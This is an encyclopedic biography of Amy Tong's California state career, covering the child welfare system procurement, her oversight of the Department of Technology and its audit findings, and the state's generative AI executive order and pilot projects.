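# Amy Tong: career in California state government, from state technology chief to Government Operations Secretary

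## Early posts and the child welfare system, 1994 to 2016

Amy Tong is a technology manager who worked for the State of California for about 31 years and rose from entry-level programmer to the governor's cabinet. She ran the state's technology department from 2016 to 2021 and its Government Operations Agency from 2022 to 2025. She left state government in January 2026 and now works at the lobbying firm Ballard Partners. She has a bachelor's degree in management information systems and an MBA, both from California State University, Sacramento.

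Most of the years in the table below come from two official notices, *Governor Brown Announces Appointments* (Office of Governor Edmund G. Brown Jr., June 2016) and *Governor Newsom announces appointments 7.8.2026* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026).

| Years | Post | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2008 | Entry-level programmer, rising to acting chief information officer | State Water Resources Control Board |
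| 2008–2011 | Chief of the data center; assistant division chief | California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) |
| 2011–2012 | Chief technology officer | State Board of Equalization (BOE) |
| 2012–2014 | Deputy director and chief information officer | California State Lottery |
| 2014–2016 | Chief deputy director; agency chief information officer | Office of Systems Integration (OSI), Health and Human Services Agency |
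| 2016–2021 | Director and State Chief Information Officer | California Department of Technology (CDT) |
| 2022 | Director | Office of Digital Innovation (ODI) |
| 2022–2025 | Secretary | Government Operations Agency (GovOps) |
| 2025–2026 | Senior counselor | Office of the Governor |
| Since 2026 | Partner; chair of the Emerging Tech and AI Group | Ballard Partners |

### How California runs its technology

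Each California department has a chief information officer (CIO), who looks after its systems. Departments belong to agencies, each of which has a cabinet secretary and its own information officer. The State Chief Information Officer (state CIO) ranks above all these information officers. *Amy Tong* (2018), a conference profile from Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments improve their digital services, describes the state CIO's job as advising the governor, setting statewide plans and standards, and coordinating the agency officers. The state CIO also directs CDT, which approves large IT projects and then oversees them. CDT is part of GovOps, a cabinet-level agency that covers personnel, pensions, tax collection and IT, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom picks former CIO Amy Tong to lead government operations*. A department that wants a big new computer system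 therefore needs approval from officials outside its own chain of command. Tong spent her first 22 years in state government among the officials who have to seek that approval.

### From the Water Board to the Office of Systems Integration

Her first employer was the State Water Resources Control Board, which regulates water rights and water quality. She started there as an entry-level programmer, according to California State University's profile *Amy Tong*. *California State Lottery appoints Amy Tong as new deputy director for IT*, published by Techwire, a news site about California government technology, reported that she had held several technology jobs of increasing responsibility at the board. Brown's office listed her as acting CIO for all 14 years, from 1994 to 2008, but it most likely paired her last title with her total years of service. It is unknown when she became acting CIO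 or which systems she worked on.

Tong next worked at CalPERS, the pension system for state and local government employees. The official notices list her as chief of the data center from 2008 to 2011. *CA Board of Equalization appoints chief information officer, chief technology officer*, by Techwire editor Maile, instead lists her as assistant chief of the Technology Services and Support Division from April 2009. Techwire's later report on the Lottery job lists both posts. She seems to have joined in 2008 to run the data center and taken the division post the following April, but it is unclear whether she kept the first job alongside the second.

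Jerome Horton, chairman of BOE, the elected state tax board, probably announced Tong's appointment as its chief technology officer between late August and December 2011. He also announced the appointments of Brenda Fleming as CIO and Eric Steen as director of a project called the Centralized Revenue Opportunity System. Maile's report of the announcement is undated, but Fleming was filling a job that Anna Brannen had held since 2007, and the Office of Governor Edmund G. Brown Jr. announced Brannen's move to the California Technology Agency on 19 August 2011, in a notice also titled *Governor Brown Announces Appointments* (2011). The available sources do not describe Tong's work as chief technology officer, and the revenue system was Steen's project, so it would be wrong to credit her with it.

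Sources also disagree on who employed her in those years. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom named the Department of Tax and Fee Administration in *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 12.1.21* (2021). Government Technology, a trade magazine, repeated this in 2022, and the governor's office did so again in July 2026. But California created that department only in 2017, when it took over most of BOE's work. Horton's announcement and Brown's 2016 notice correctly name BOE. Newsom's staff presumably substituted the successor's name.

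Tong joined the California State Lottery on 24 December 2012 as deputy director for information technology, in effect its CIO. She replaced Ellen Ishimoto, who had left earlier that year. This is Tong's first post with concrete achievements on record. Techwire's *2014 Year in Review* credited her with overseeing the technology California needed to join Powerball, a multi-state lottery. During her time there, the Lottery also launched a mobile app for players and bought business intelligence software to analyse its data, but Techwire did not describe her part in either project.

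In July 2014 she became both chief deputy director of the Office of Systems Integration (OSI) and agency CIO for the Health and Human Services Agency. Techwire's review, written that year, and Government Technology's *Amy Tong Named Permanent California CIO* both give this date. One 2026 article dates the agency post to 2013, when she was still at the Lottery. The state had set up OSI in 2005 to manage health and human services IT projects too large or complex for one department. Its projects included welfare automation, the modernisation of unemployment insurance, and the child welfare case management system, which gave rise to the best-documented episode of her early career.

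### The 2015 child welfare decision

County social workers in California record reports of abuse, foster placements and court dates in a statewide computer system from 1997. By 2015 more than 25,000 state and county employees used it daily. It worked, but it fell short of federal requirements, and the state had avoided a $30 million federal penalty in 2006 by promising to replace it. The fullest account of what followed comes from Wilkening and Drown (2016). Mike Wilkening was then undersecretary of the Health and Human Services Agency and Stuart Drown was a deputy secretary at the Government Operations Agency, so they were describing a decision that they and their superiors had made.

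The state planned to issue a request for proposals (RFP), the document that invites companies to bid, on 24 November 2015 for a $500 million project. The RFP had taken nearly three years and was in its seventh version. It followed the waterfall method, in which the buyer writes down every requirement at the start, one company builds the whole system, and users get it at the end, in this case at least five years later. Wilkening and Drown wrote that few people involved were happy with the RFP, and that the state already had a string of failed IT projects, with costs in the hundreds of millions.

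Will Lightbourne, the director of the Department of Social Services, had asked Dan Hon of Code for America to review the draft. Hon thought its chances of success were very low. In early October 2015 he and Jennifer Pahlka, the organisation's founder, took their worries to Wilkening and Drown at a conference. A week later the two of them, with Todd Park, a former chief technology officer of the United States, met Wilkening and Marybel Batjer, the GovOps secretary. They listed four weaknesses:

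- Three committees at different levels of government would share control, and no single person would answer for the result.
- The design relied on old technology.
- The 2021 delivery date would probably slip.
- County social workers had no regular way to shape the system while a company was building it.

They instead proposed modular procurement, buying a large system through a series of small contracts. The child welfare system could be divided fairly naturally, since intake of new reports, licensing of children's homes, case management, court work and payments are separate activities. The state would bid out each piece separately and put it to use as soon as it worked, with social workers testing it throughout. 18F, a federal team that helped other government bodies buy and build software, reasoned that once a single company is deep into a giant contract, the government can't realistically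 replace it, however late or poor the work. With modular contracts, the state can replace a company that fails on one module without endangering the rest.

The argument is good, but it leaves out the work of making the pieces fit together, which shifts from the company to the state when many small contracts replace a single one. Wilkening and Drown admitted that California had never bought software this way, and 18F conceded that the plan would need a strong contract management team. Some people inside CDT also objected because they were committed to improving the waterfall method and didn't want to divert staff to a method they considered untested.

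The state first had to know whether its own laws allowed the change. On Park's advice, Batjer and Wilkening picked a team of five and gave it a room at GovOps. The members were Hon; Tong, for OSI; Kevin Gaines, a branch chief at Social Services; Alex Chin, a procurement manager at CDT; and a senior attorney from the Department of General Services. They went through statutes and regulations to separate actual requirements from habits that officials had come to treat as law. Hon recalled in *A New Approach to Procuring Government Technology in California* that they asked whether any rule prevented the state from developing software in stages, how flexible its IT policies were, and which risks those policies were meant to control. They also asked how the original RFP might be divided into smaller ones and what skills the state would need to manage them.

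The work took about a week. By 13 November the team had concluded that no law or regulation stood in the way.

Hon and the two officials name Tong as a member, but neither account attributes a particular finding or argument to her. OSI had spent two years preparing the RFP with Social Services, and Tong had been its second-in-command for 16 months, so she was helping to decide whether to drop her own office's work. Code for America, not Tong, prompted the change, and Batjer, Wilkening and Lightbourne made the final decision.

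After the team reported, Batjer and Wilkening quickly got approval from the Governor's Office and the Department of Finance, then briefed the Legislature, while Lightbourne had to persuade the counties that they would have more say under the new plan. Batjer won over the doubters in CDT partly by calling the plan a "demonstration project". On 20 November, four days before the RFP was due to be released, OSI and Social Services announced that they were shelving it. They called a meeting of vendors for 4 December and expected fewer than a dozen. About 200 took part, in the room or by phone, and many were new to the state's officials.

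18F then sent six people to Sacramento for a two-day workshop. Within a month, they and state staff had cut a 1,500-page contracting document down to a 10-page statement of work and 60 pages of mandatory terms for the first modules, so that small companies could afford to bid. By the time Wilkening and Drown wrote their account, the state had issued four RFPs and awarded two contracts. This is decent evidence that the new method attracted more bidders, but not evidence about the software. Everyone who described the episode had a stake in it, and 18F wrote that the outcome was uncertain.

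### What became of the system

The state renamed the project the Child Welfare Services-California Automated Response and Engagement System, or CWS-CARES, and at first delivered it in small pieces. The first release went to 22 county social workers, as Techwire reported in *Child Welfare Services' 'Snapshot' Up and Running*. It let them look up a person's history with the child welfare system. By the end of 2019, the project had three tools in use: the history search, a search for care facilities, and an assessment of children's needs and strengths.

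The project then changed course. *Child Welfare Services* (2025), a budget request from OSI's successor, the Office of Technology and Solutions Integration, describes the new approach. The core of the system would run on Salesforce, a commercial software platform, and be released in two large versions. A module for approving foster families went live in five counties in early 2022 as a demonstration. User tests in March 2024 showed that the design did not capture users' needs well enough, and that July the project began designing related functions together instead of one at a time. The office put the total cost at $1,962,004,000, a figure from the plan that the state approved in May 2023. This is nearly four times the 2015 figure of $500 million. The comparison is rough because Wilkening and Drown did not explain what their figure covered, but accounting differences seem unlikely to explain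 a gap of that size.

As late as 2025, the plan was still to start with a pilot in five counties. That December, Child Welfare Digital Services, the joint state and county organisation in charge, dropped the pilot because keeping it would have delayed the launch beyond the available funding (*Strategic Adjustment for CWS-CARES Readiness*, 2025). All 58 counties would switch to CWS-CARES on the same day in October 2026. Instead of the pilot, staff would practise on a full copy of the system filled with real case records.

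During that practice period, counties found missing or inaccurate records, including children's placements and their earlier history with child welfare services, as Child Welfare Digital Services acknowledged in its *CWS-CARES Public Library*. On 17 August 2026 the Marin County Board of Supervisors wrote to the chairs of the Legislature's budget committees, in *Request to protect child safety by delaying CWS-CARES system launch*, that the system was incomplete and the risks to children "unacceptable". The supervisors wanted a delay of six to eight months and closer legislative oversight. Del Norte County's health and human services department also wrote to legislators about the launch. According to Redwood Voice's *Del Norte County Board of Supervisors, Aug. 25, 2026* (2026), the County Welfare Directors Association had asked it to weigh in, so the letters were to some extent coordinated.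 As a critic, the association is well informed but not entirely independent, because it has a representative on the project's board.

On 3 September the board gave the counties six more weeks by moving the launch from 26 October to 7 December. Child Welfare Digital Services explained in *Important Update* (2026) that the system needed to be stable and users needed to be better prepared. The complete first version is not due until 1 May 2027, within the period when Marin's supervisors had wanted the system to launch.

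The system had not launched as of 5 December 2026. The board had voted unanimously on 2 December to begin the switch, and the old system stopped accepting new entries the next evening. On the morning of 5 December, *CWS-CARES Daily Cutover Briefing Summary* (2026), a bulletin from Child Welfare Digital Services, reported that the data transfer was 70% complete, compared with a planned 64%. Validators from four counties were to check the result before a final decision on the evening of 6 December, and the system was due to open at 7:00 the next morning.

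The new system would have known gaps when staff started using it. For example, they would be able to redact a health record entered by mistake but not delete it. More worrying for child safety, some notes of past contacts on closed cases would not be in the new system until 28 December. Until then, a hotline worker checking whether the agency had dealt with a family before would have to search the old system too.

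Little of the 2015 plan remains. It promised working pieces within weeks or months, built by separate companies and joined by open-source code. The state has instead built largely one system on one commercial platform. It is due to reach every county at once, five years after the 2021 date that Pahlka, Park and Hon had thought both too distant and too optimistic. Social workers are still involved, and the 2025 budget request included about $10.6 million for county consultants to take part in design and testing. It is impossible to know whether the shelved RFP would have done better, but its critics had good reasons to expect failure, including the state's record with such contracts. Still, the project can no longer be cited as proof that modular procurement succeeds, and it may be better evidence of how hard the method is to sustain over a decade.

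Tong left OSI in spring 2016 to become state CIO, at about the time the state expected to award the first module contract, so she was not running the project for most of that decade. Her later connection to it was through oversight. CDT, which she directed until 2021, approves and monitors projects of this kind, and she was secretary of the agency above CDT when the state approved the $1.96 billion plan.

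## State Chief Information Officer, 2016 to 2021

Carlos Ramos, state CIO since 2011, retired in spring 2016, and Tong took over CDT as acting director. Government Technology dated the change to March and Stanford University's profile of Tong to 1 April, which could both be right if Ramos left at the end of March. Governor Brown made Tong permanent director on 30 June. The Senate confirmed her in 2017, according to *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 4.16.20* (Office of the Governor of California, 2020), the notice of her reappointment by Brown's successor, Gavin Newsom.

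When she took over, the chief information security officer had already left, in March 2016, and the chief counsel and the deputy in charge of policy were also leaving.

Newsom announced on 1 December 2021 that she would move to ODI. She probably left CDT at the turn of the year, since a CDT letter of 17 December still listed her as director and John Thomas Flynn, California's first state CIO, expected her to start at ODI on 1 January 2022. Flynn counted her as the fifth state CIO and the longest-serving. Her deputy, Russ Nichols, ran CDT until Newsom chose a permanent successor, according to the California Department of Technology's *Liana Bailey-Crimmins Appointed State CIO and CDT Director* (2022).

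### What the job controls

CDT approves and oversees large projects, runs the purchasing for them, and writes the state's IT policies and security standards. It also provides services such as networks and data storage to other departments. It had almost 900 staff in Tong's last year.

Her authority had clear limits. Departments run their own systems, and CDT can leave projects of $5 million or less to those with a good record. Its security rules bind only bodies under the governor's direct authority (108 in 2021), not the courts or the constitutional offices. Techwire noted in 2020 that some lawmakers had criticised Tong over technical problems at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), even though the DMV has its own CIO.

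### How CDT approves and oversees a project

In 2016 CDT fully introduced a new approval process, the Project Approval Lifecycle. The old one had let through several projects that later ran into trouble, including a State Controller's Office system on which the state spent more than $200 million over nearly nine years before the office ended the vendor's contract. The California State Auditor's *California Department of Technology* (2023) describes four stages:

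1. **Business analysis.** The department explains the problem and why it is worth paying to solve.
2. **Alternatives analysis.** It compares possible solutions.
3. **Solution development.** It chooses a supplier, with CDT running or overseeing the procurement.
4. **Project readiness.** It fixes the costs and schedule against which CDT will measure the project.

Work can start only after CDT has approved all four. According to CDT's figures, the median project took a little over 13 months to get through approval in both 2017 and 2018. Of three approved projects the auditors examined, one took 11 months and the other two took nearly four years each.

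One example is the DMV's Digital eXperience Platform, which is meant to replace the department's obsolete core systems in three phases. The DMV worked out the costs in 2020, and the 2021 state budget provided $193.5 million over three years. The first phase covered occupational licences. Bidders had to demonstrate their products, and CDT and the DMV agreed to extend the schedule to give them time to prepare, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Digital eXperience Platform (DXP) Project* (2025). Deloitte won the contract in September 2021, and the system went live in October 2022. CDT's project office issued the RFP for the second phase, vehicle registration, on 1 December 2021, as Techwire's *State RFP Opens Foundational Modernization Phase* reported, and Deloitte won that contract too.

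Once work begins, CDT staff rate each project's health. In November 2022 they rated the DMV project yellow, meaning it might soon need correction. The schedule had no slack, the scope had grown and too many jobs were vacant. At that point CDT can order an independent assessment, a remediation plan or extra reports, or require the department to seek approval before taking the next step. It can also suspend or terminate the project. When costs, schedule or scope differ from the plan by more than 10%, the department normally files a special project report. If CDT approves the report, the project gets a new baseline.

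CDT acted most firmly on the DMV project during procurement. Bids for the third phase, which covered driver licences, were far over budget. A second attempt drew a single offer, 56% above the estimate, and the DMV and CDT refused to award the contract. This almost certainly happened after Tong had left CDT. The refusal suggests that CDT has most leverage before anyone signs a contract, because stopping a project later leaves the department with a half-built system and the old one still to replace.

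The project's original budget is uncertain. The DMV gives $388.9 million and the California State Auditor gives $414.7 million. In 2025 the DMV reported that one-time costs had risen by an average of 60% since its 2020 estimate.

### The innovation office and the Vision plans

Within months of taking over, Tong set up an Office of Digital Innovation and Technology Engagement inside CDT. It included an Innovation Lab where departments could try out ideas without investing much. In 2016, she told NationSwell, a news site about social problem-solving, that she wanted people to see CDT as more than the department that keeps existing systems running. The ODI that she later directed was a different office, which Newsom proposed in 2019 as a separate body under GovOps. It took its name from CDT's office.

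In the same interview, she argued that state employees are often less constrained than they think. When people told her that a law or policy prevented a new approach, she asked when they had last read it. "Nine out of 10 times", she said, they had not read it. This was an informal estimate, but it fits her experience in 2015, when her team found no legal obstacle to changing the child welfare project.

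Some of the obstacles were real, though, and CDT could have removed them. Several agencies later told the California State Auditor that the approval process was too rigid for projects built in small pieces. CDT disagreed, but it did not require departments to even consider building projects that way. This omission is surprising because Tong, who led CDT, had helped bring modular procurement to California.

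Her main planning document was Vision 2020, a strategy for 2017 to 2020 that CDT wrote with input from hundreds of state officials. Its three goals were a single "digital government", secure services and a skilled workforce. CDT reported that by the end of 2018 it had completed fewer than half of the planned initiatives under each goal (California Department of Technology (2018)).

Some of CDT's own figures improved considerably. The median time for a competitive technology procurement fell from 13.5 months in 2017 to 9 in 2018. The California Department of Technology's *California Information Technology Annual Report 2019* (2019) then gave a median of 6 months. The number of large projects finished on time and within budget rose from 5 in 2016 to 11 in 2018, but CDT counted a project as on time if it met the latest approved schedule, even if that was much later than the original. The procurement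 figures are more convincing, although a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Two of the four procurements that the auditors later reviewed took 22 and 30 months.

CDT also built up its security work. In April 2017 it opened a centre that monitors the state's network for attacks around the clock (California Department of Technology, *California Information Technology Annual Report 2017*, 2017). In October 2021 the Newsom administration released Cal-Secure, a five-year plan listing the protections that every department under the governor must have, such as phishing defences and security training for staff. Tong left about two months later, so her successors are mostly responsible for the plan's results.

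Vision 2023, the successor to Vision 2020, covered 2021 to 2023. It set five goals, including easier and fairer public services and more sharing of technology. CDT had counted 79 case management systems across 22 agencies, an example of the duplication to be reduced.

### Pandemic technology

CDT had some experience with emergency work before COVID-19. During the wildfires and power shutoffs of 2019, it and other state bodies built response.ca.gov, an emergency information website, in one day.

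The most specific account of its pandemic work is in a letter that CDT sent to the State Auditor in February 2023. It listed:

- 75 competitive procurements completed within weeks
- seven statewide "mission-critical" systems put into use within a few months
- a public website with more than 20 data dashboards and over 100 million visits
- technology for the statewide vaccine programme

CDT did not name the seven systems in the letter. It was defending itself against a critical audit, so it had reason to present its work favorably. The website may not have been CDT's work, because the California State Auditor credits the state's COVID-19 information site to ODI, then a separate office.

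Pam Haase, CDT's chief of technology policy, managed the COVID-19 vaccine project on special assignment. She oversaw the network of vaccine providers and distribution as the state extended eligibility to children aged 12 to 15, according to the California Department of Technology's *Governor Newsom Appoints Pam Haase as Deputy Director of Strategic Initiatives* (2021). CDT also helped departments with contact tracing and the move to remote work. With the California Military Department, it ran 92 rapid security checks on state bodies as their staff began working from home.

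According to a speaker profile published by the Public Policy Institute of California, a research organisation, Tong guided the building of "more than 40" new technology tools. The profile mentions systems for hospital capacity, public health reporting, remote learning, telework, vaccination and wildfire response, but does not list the 40 tools. The number is plausible if it includes small tools and work by other departments, but speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, so it shouldn't be treated as an independent count.

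### The start of the broadband network

In July 2021 Newsom signed Senate Bill 156, which gave CDT responsibility for a state-owned "middle mile" network. A middle-mile network uses high-capacity lines to connect the internet's main backbone to the local networks that reach homes and businesses. The state reasoned that internet companies would serve more rural and poor areas if they could use public lines instead of building their own.

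The network's $3.25 billion budget probably explains most of CDT's unusually large 2021–22 budget, which Flynn reported as $3.8 billion. For comparison, the governor proposed about $830 million for CDT in 2023–24. Tong was in charge for only the first five months after the law passed, so she oversaw the start of the programme but not its construction.

### The State Auditor's findings

The California State Auditor, who is independent of the governor, repeatedly criticised CDT during and after Tong's term. StateScoop's *California IT department ‘high-risk’ agency, auditor says* reports that the office again classed CDT as a "high-risk" agency in August 2021. The Auditor's broadest review came out in April 2023 and covered the strategic plans for 2017 to 2023, security reviews since July 2018 and older project records, with some evidence as recent as January 2023. By then Tong was GovOps secretary,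 and CDT sent its reply to the Auditor through her.

**Strategic planning.** The auditors found that Vision 2023 had no measurable objectives and listed challenges as questions without answering them. Vision 2020 was slightly more detailed but also lacked measures of success. CDT replied that its goals were aspirational and that its approach suited California. Both plans date from Tong's term, so this criticism applies to her directly, although auditors had found the same fault in 2013. She bears less responsibility for CDT's failure to list the outdated systems that most needed replacing, because the law requiring such a list took effect only in September 2021.

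CDT scores the information security of high-risk bodies from 0 to 4, using its own audits and technical tests by the Military Department. It had planned to score 39 of them by June 2021 but had scored only 18, according to the California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Update* (2022). CDT had promised to publish scores on a dashboard in autumn 2018.

In its reply, sent while Tong was still director, CDT said that pandemic work had taken priority and that it would complete 48 of the 52 audits planned for the four-year cycle. It completed all 48, five of them after the cycle ended. The pandemic is a reasonable excuse for some of the delay, but the cycle had begun 20 months before March 2020. Some bodies outside CDT's authority had also refused audits, and CDT could not quickly fill the gaps in its schedule.

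The scores were poor, averaging 1.3 across the 43 bodies that had them by December 2022. Of the 28 that CDT had reassessed, 14 had got worse and 12 had improved. CDT pointed to other measures, such as a fall from 22% to 14% between 2019 and 2022 in the share of staff who clicked on phishing messages. That was progress on one common kind of attack, but the average score on the broader technical tests rose only from 53 to 55. These figures include the year after Tong left, so she shares responsibility for them with her successors.

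The most serious finding about Tong's term concerns project oversight. CDT could not show that it had suspended or terminated any project since 2016, or that it had required a corrective action plan for any of the four troubled projects in the audit, which included the DMV platform and the child welfare system. Persistent problems go up to CDT's director and senior deputies, who decide whether to take these steps, so for most of the period the decision was up to Tong and her deputies.

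CDT's staff rated FI$Cal, the state's new financial system, as a significant risk for nearly two years in a row, but CDT did not intervene. In one oversight report, the staff recommended that the project's steering committee consider delaying the launch at 64 agencies. The auditors pointed out in August 2018 that CDT published this report one day after the committee had decided to go ahead. The project had cost $960.2 million by June 2022, compared with a 2012 estimate of $616.8 million.

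The approval process had weaknesses too. A plan to modernise the unemployment and disability benefit systems had reached the last of the four stages when a team of experts Newsom had appointed reviewed it during the pandemic. The team recommended starting again, with smaller steps and more attention to users. CDT approved a return to planning in June 2021, and the project was back in the first stage when the audit came out.

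CDT replied that it preferred to help departments early instead of punishing them later. It reported that 62.5% of state projects from 2018 to 2022 had succeeded and none had failed, compared with industry averages of 31% for success and 19% for failure. The California State Auditor objected that CDT had not provided these figures during the audit and had not explained the number or size of the projects they covered. The zero failure rate is also weak evidence because CDT did not terminate projects and could approve new deadlines for late ones.

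Part of the problem was the structure of the job. The state CIO advises the governor on technology but must also be willing to stop projects run by the governor's other appointees. CDT staff who help a department plan a project later judge its progress. Auditors had raised concerns about CDT's independence since 2009, seven years before Tong took over. In 2023, they urged the Legislature to create an independent oversight board or committee. CDT responded that a 2012 reorganisation, approved by the Legislature, had deliberately placed it in the executive branch.

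## Secretary of Government Operations and the state's generative AI programme, 2022 to 2025

Tong had run ODI for about five weeks when the position overseeing it, GovOps secretary, became vacant. StateScoop reported that Yolanda Richardson was leaving the post to run San Francisco Medi-Cal, which provides health coverage to the city's low-income residents. Newsom announced on 7 February 2022 that Tong would replace her. Noone called the appointment unexpected in *California Gov. Newsom Taps Former CIO Amy Tong to Lead GovOps*.

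Tong most likely took up the post in March 2022, a few weeks after the announcement. Stanford University's profile of her and StateScoop's *California tax director named new secretary of GovOps agency* both give that month as the start of her term. The job required Senate confirmation, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Appoints Government Operations Agency and State Transportation Agency Secretaries*, but neither that notice nor the later biographies give the date of the vote.

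Going by these dates, she led ODI for three months at most. StateScoop's *Amy Tong, California’s longtime public servant, leaves state government*, a February 2026 retrospective, lists the directorship alongside her years as state CIO and secretary, which makes it seem more important than it was. Jeffery Marino was ODI's director by the time it worked on AI.

### The agency and the $67 billion figure

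GovOps dates from 2013 and includes 13 departments. Tong's portfolio included CDT, the pension and tax bodies, and the state's purchasing, real estate and personnel system. It also included compensation for crime victims, the financial system FI$Cal and a database that tracks students from early childhood into work.

The biography of Tong published by Ballard Partners, her current employer, credits her with a "$67B portfolio and 22,000 employees" as secretary "and previously" as state CIO. The figures can only describe the agency, because CDT was far smaller. The biography gives no breakdown or year, so the total cannot be reconciled with the agency's own budget. A sum that large probably includes pension payments, which pass through the agency's departments but which a secretary cannot redirect, so it is a better measure of the agency's reach than of the money she managed.

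The same biography credits her with building the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. That centre belongs to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and StateScoop described her as a senior adviser to it, so "building" seems to overstate her role.

### What the executive order required

On 6 September 2023 Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on generative AI (GenAI), software that produces text, images, code or other content. The table compares the main tasks and deadlines in the State of California's *Executive order* with what followed. Most of the later publication dates come from the State of California's *Reports*.

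| Due | Task | Offices responsible | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 | Report on the best uses and main risks of GenAI | GovOps, CDT, ODI, Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development | Published 21 November 2023 |
| Early November 2023 | Inventory of high-risk GenAI already in use | All departments under the governor, reporting to CDT | CDT declined to release it |
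| January 2024 | Guidelines for buying, use and training | GovOps, General Services, CDT, Cybersecurity Integration Center | Published 21 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | Secure environments for testing | CDT | Pilots moved into one from May 2024 |
| March 2024 | Analysis of GenAI threats to energy infrastructure | Cybersecurity Integration Center, State Threat Assessment Center | Classified |
| July 2024 | Guidelines on effects on vulnerable communities | GovOps, CDT, ODI | Published December 2024 |
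| July 2024 | Consideration of pilot projects | All agencies under the governor | Five pilots from May 2024 |
| July 2024 | Training for state workers | GovOps, CDT, Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | Began with purchasing staff in March 2024 |
| January 2025 | New terms for project approval, procurement and contracts | GovOps, General Services, CDT | Summary published February 2025 |
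| January 2025 | Criteria for judging effects on state workers | GovOps, Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | Published July 2025 |

The order also required the governor's business office to plan a 2024 summit with Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, and lawyers in every department to consider how GenAI might affect the rules their department enforces. GovOps had to consult state workers or their unions on most of the guidelines.

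Several documents came out late. The most awkward delay was to the guidelines on vulnerable communities, which departments were supposed to use in deciding whether to adopt a tool. They came out five months after the deadline. By then the pilots' planned six-month test period had ended, but the state had not yet signed contracts to deploy anything.

The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* describes the agency as leading the GenAI work across the administration. In practice, the agency coordinated other offices. CDT ran the test environment and advised on risk, ODI wrote guidance for departments, General Services handled purchasing rules, and Human Resources handled training. Newsom set the policy and made many of the announcements. Tong led the group and spoke for it.

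### The report on benefits and risks

The State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) lists no authors. The order had assigned it to the four offices in the table. KEYT's *Governor’s Office issues initial generative artificial intelligence report on Tuesday* identified Tong as leader of the team that delivered it, and StateScoop described a task force that included Liana Bailey-Crimmins, who succeeded Tong as state CIO.

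The team took seven risk categories from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, and added the eighth in this list:

- **Validity and reliability:** a model can invent facts and present them as true.
- **Safety:** people may use it where mistakes are dangerous, or to help design weapons.
- **Accountability and transparency:** it can be hard to trace where an answer came from or who is liable for it.
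- **Security and resiliency:** an attacker can write inputs that manipulate the model into harmful actions.
- **Explainability and interpretability:** the reasons a model gives for an answer may not be the real ones.
- **Privacy:** a model can reveal or infer personal details, and removing them from it is difficult.
- **Fairness:** many models work better in English than in other languages.
- **Workforce and labour impacts:** some workers may lose their jobs, and others will need retraining.

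Within each category, the team sorted risks into those that GenAI shares with older AI, those it makes worse and those it creates. The team classed invented facts as a new risk, for example, and biased recommendations as an old one that GenAI makes worse. It did not rank or weight the categories, so a department could not tell from them what to worry about most.

The team advised that a human must review any GenAI output that led to a decision about someone's eligibility for a public programme or benefits. For high-risk systems, it recommended deliberately trying to make the system fail before launch, monitoring it afterwards and giving people a way to appeal. Under interim rules, state employees could use only tools that the state provided, and could never enter residents' data into free public chatbots. They also had to check GenAI output for accuracy and paraphrase it instead of copying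 it. Tong said at the time that the state would learn how to use the technology through "careful use and well-designed trials".

### Buying rules and training

The buying guidelines followed on 21 March 2024. The document lists CDT, General Services, ODI and Human Resources as authors. In the California Government Operations Agency's *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024), Tong called the guidelines "best practices and parameters" for safe and effective use.

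The State of California (2024) distinguished intentional purchases, where a department sets out to buy GenAI, from incidental ones, where GenAI comes inside another product, such as an update to office software. All departments had to prepare for incidental purchases by putting an executive in charge of monitoring GenAI, sending leaders and purchasing staff to training, and reviewing their employee policies. A department that wanted to buy GenAI intentionally also had to define the problem first, involve the employees who would use the tool, assess its risks, test it and set up a team to keep evaluating it.

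The purchase then went through several checks:

1. The department asked for bids in writing and required bidders to disclose any GenAI in their offers.
2. Its CIO evaluated the risk and consulted CDT.
3. CDT supplied an assessment for the purchasing file, and the contract included special GenAI terms that came out of the consultation.
4. If the company later added GenAI or changed the underlying technology, the department had to go back to CDT.

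The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* made the disclosure requirement effective on the day of publication and required full compliance by 30 April. The guidelines as a whole took effect on 1 July.

Marino described them as "tools, not rules" in StateScoop's *‘Tools, not rules’* (2024) and said that departments were responsible for any harm their GenAI caused. The phrase understates how much of the document is mandatory, but departments did make the final decision. They had to consult CDT, but each judged its own need and was responsible for its own risk, much as with the large IT projects that CDT oversaw under Tong.

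Training began on 29 March 2024 with purchasing officials. The state planned to start with executives and specialists in law, labour relations and privacy, followed by programme and technical staff and then the general workforce. The Department of Human Resources later released the first GenAI course for state employees. The State of California's *Latest news* called this the largest effort of its kind by any state, but did not give attendance or results.

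### The five pilots

In January 2024 the state asked companies to propose GenAI tools for five problems. On 9 May it announced agreements in the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024), which lists five companies. The agency's contracts page refers to six vendors and does not explain the difference.

| Task | Department | Companies tested | Contract announced in April 2025 |
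|---|---|---|---|
| Find places where pedestrians and cyclists are at risk | Transportation (Caltrans) | Deloitte, INRIX | Deloitte, using Google's Gemini |
| Analyse traffic to reduce congestion | Caltrans | Accenture, Deloitte | Accenture, using OpenAI models through Microsoft |
| Help call centre staff answer tax questions | Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA) | Ignyte, SymSoft | SymSoft, using Anthropic's Claude |
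| Translate information about benefits | Health and Human Services Agency | Accenture | None |
| Document health facility inspections | Public Health | Accenture, Ignyte | None |

The state paid each company $1 and gave it six months to test its tools with state staff in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that CDT ran, using real data that was already public. CDT assessed accuracy, security and privacy, and ODI was to help evaluate the tools before the state signed any larger contract. Testing two companies on most tasks was a sensible way to buy an unfamiliar technology, because it let departments compare products before paying for one. The approach was also consistent with the argument for small contracts that Tong had heard on the child welfare project in 2015.

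Tong said, "Our job is to learn by testing," and promised "a human in the loop at every step". She declined to tell the Associated Press when the state would deploy a tool, but said it was moving as fast as it could and that "GenAI doesn't wait for you" (Nguyễn, 2024, *California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access*). An administration spokesperson said all the tools were low risk because they did not handle confidential or personal information.

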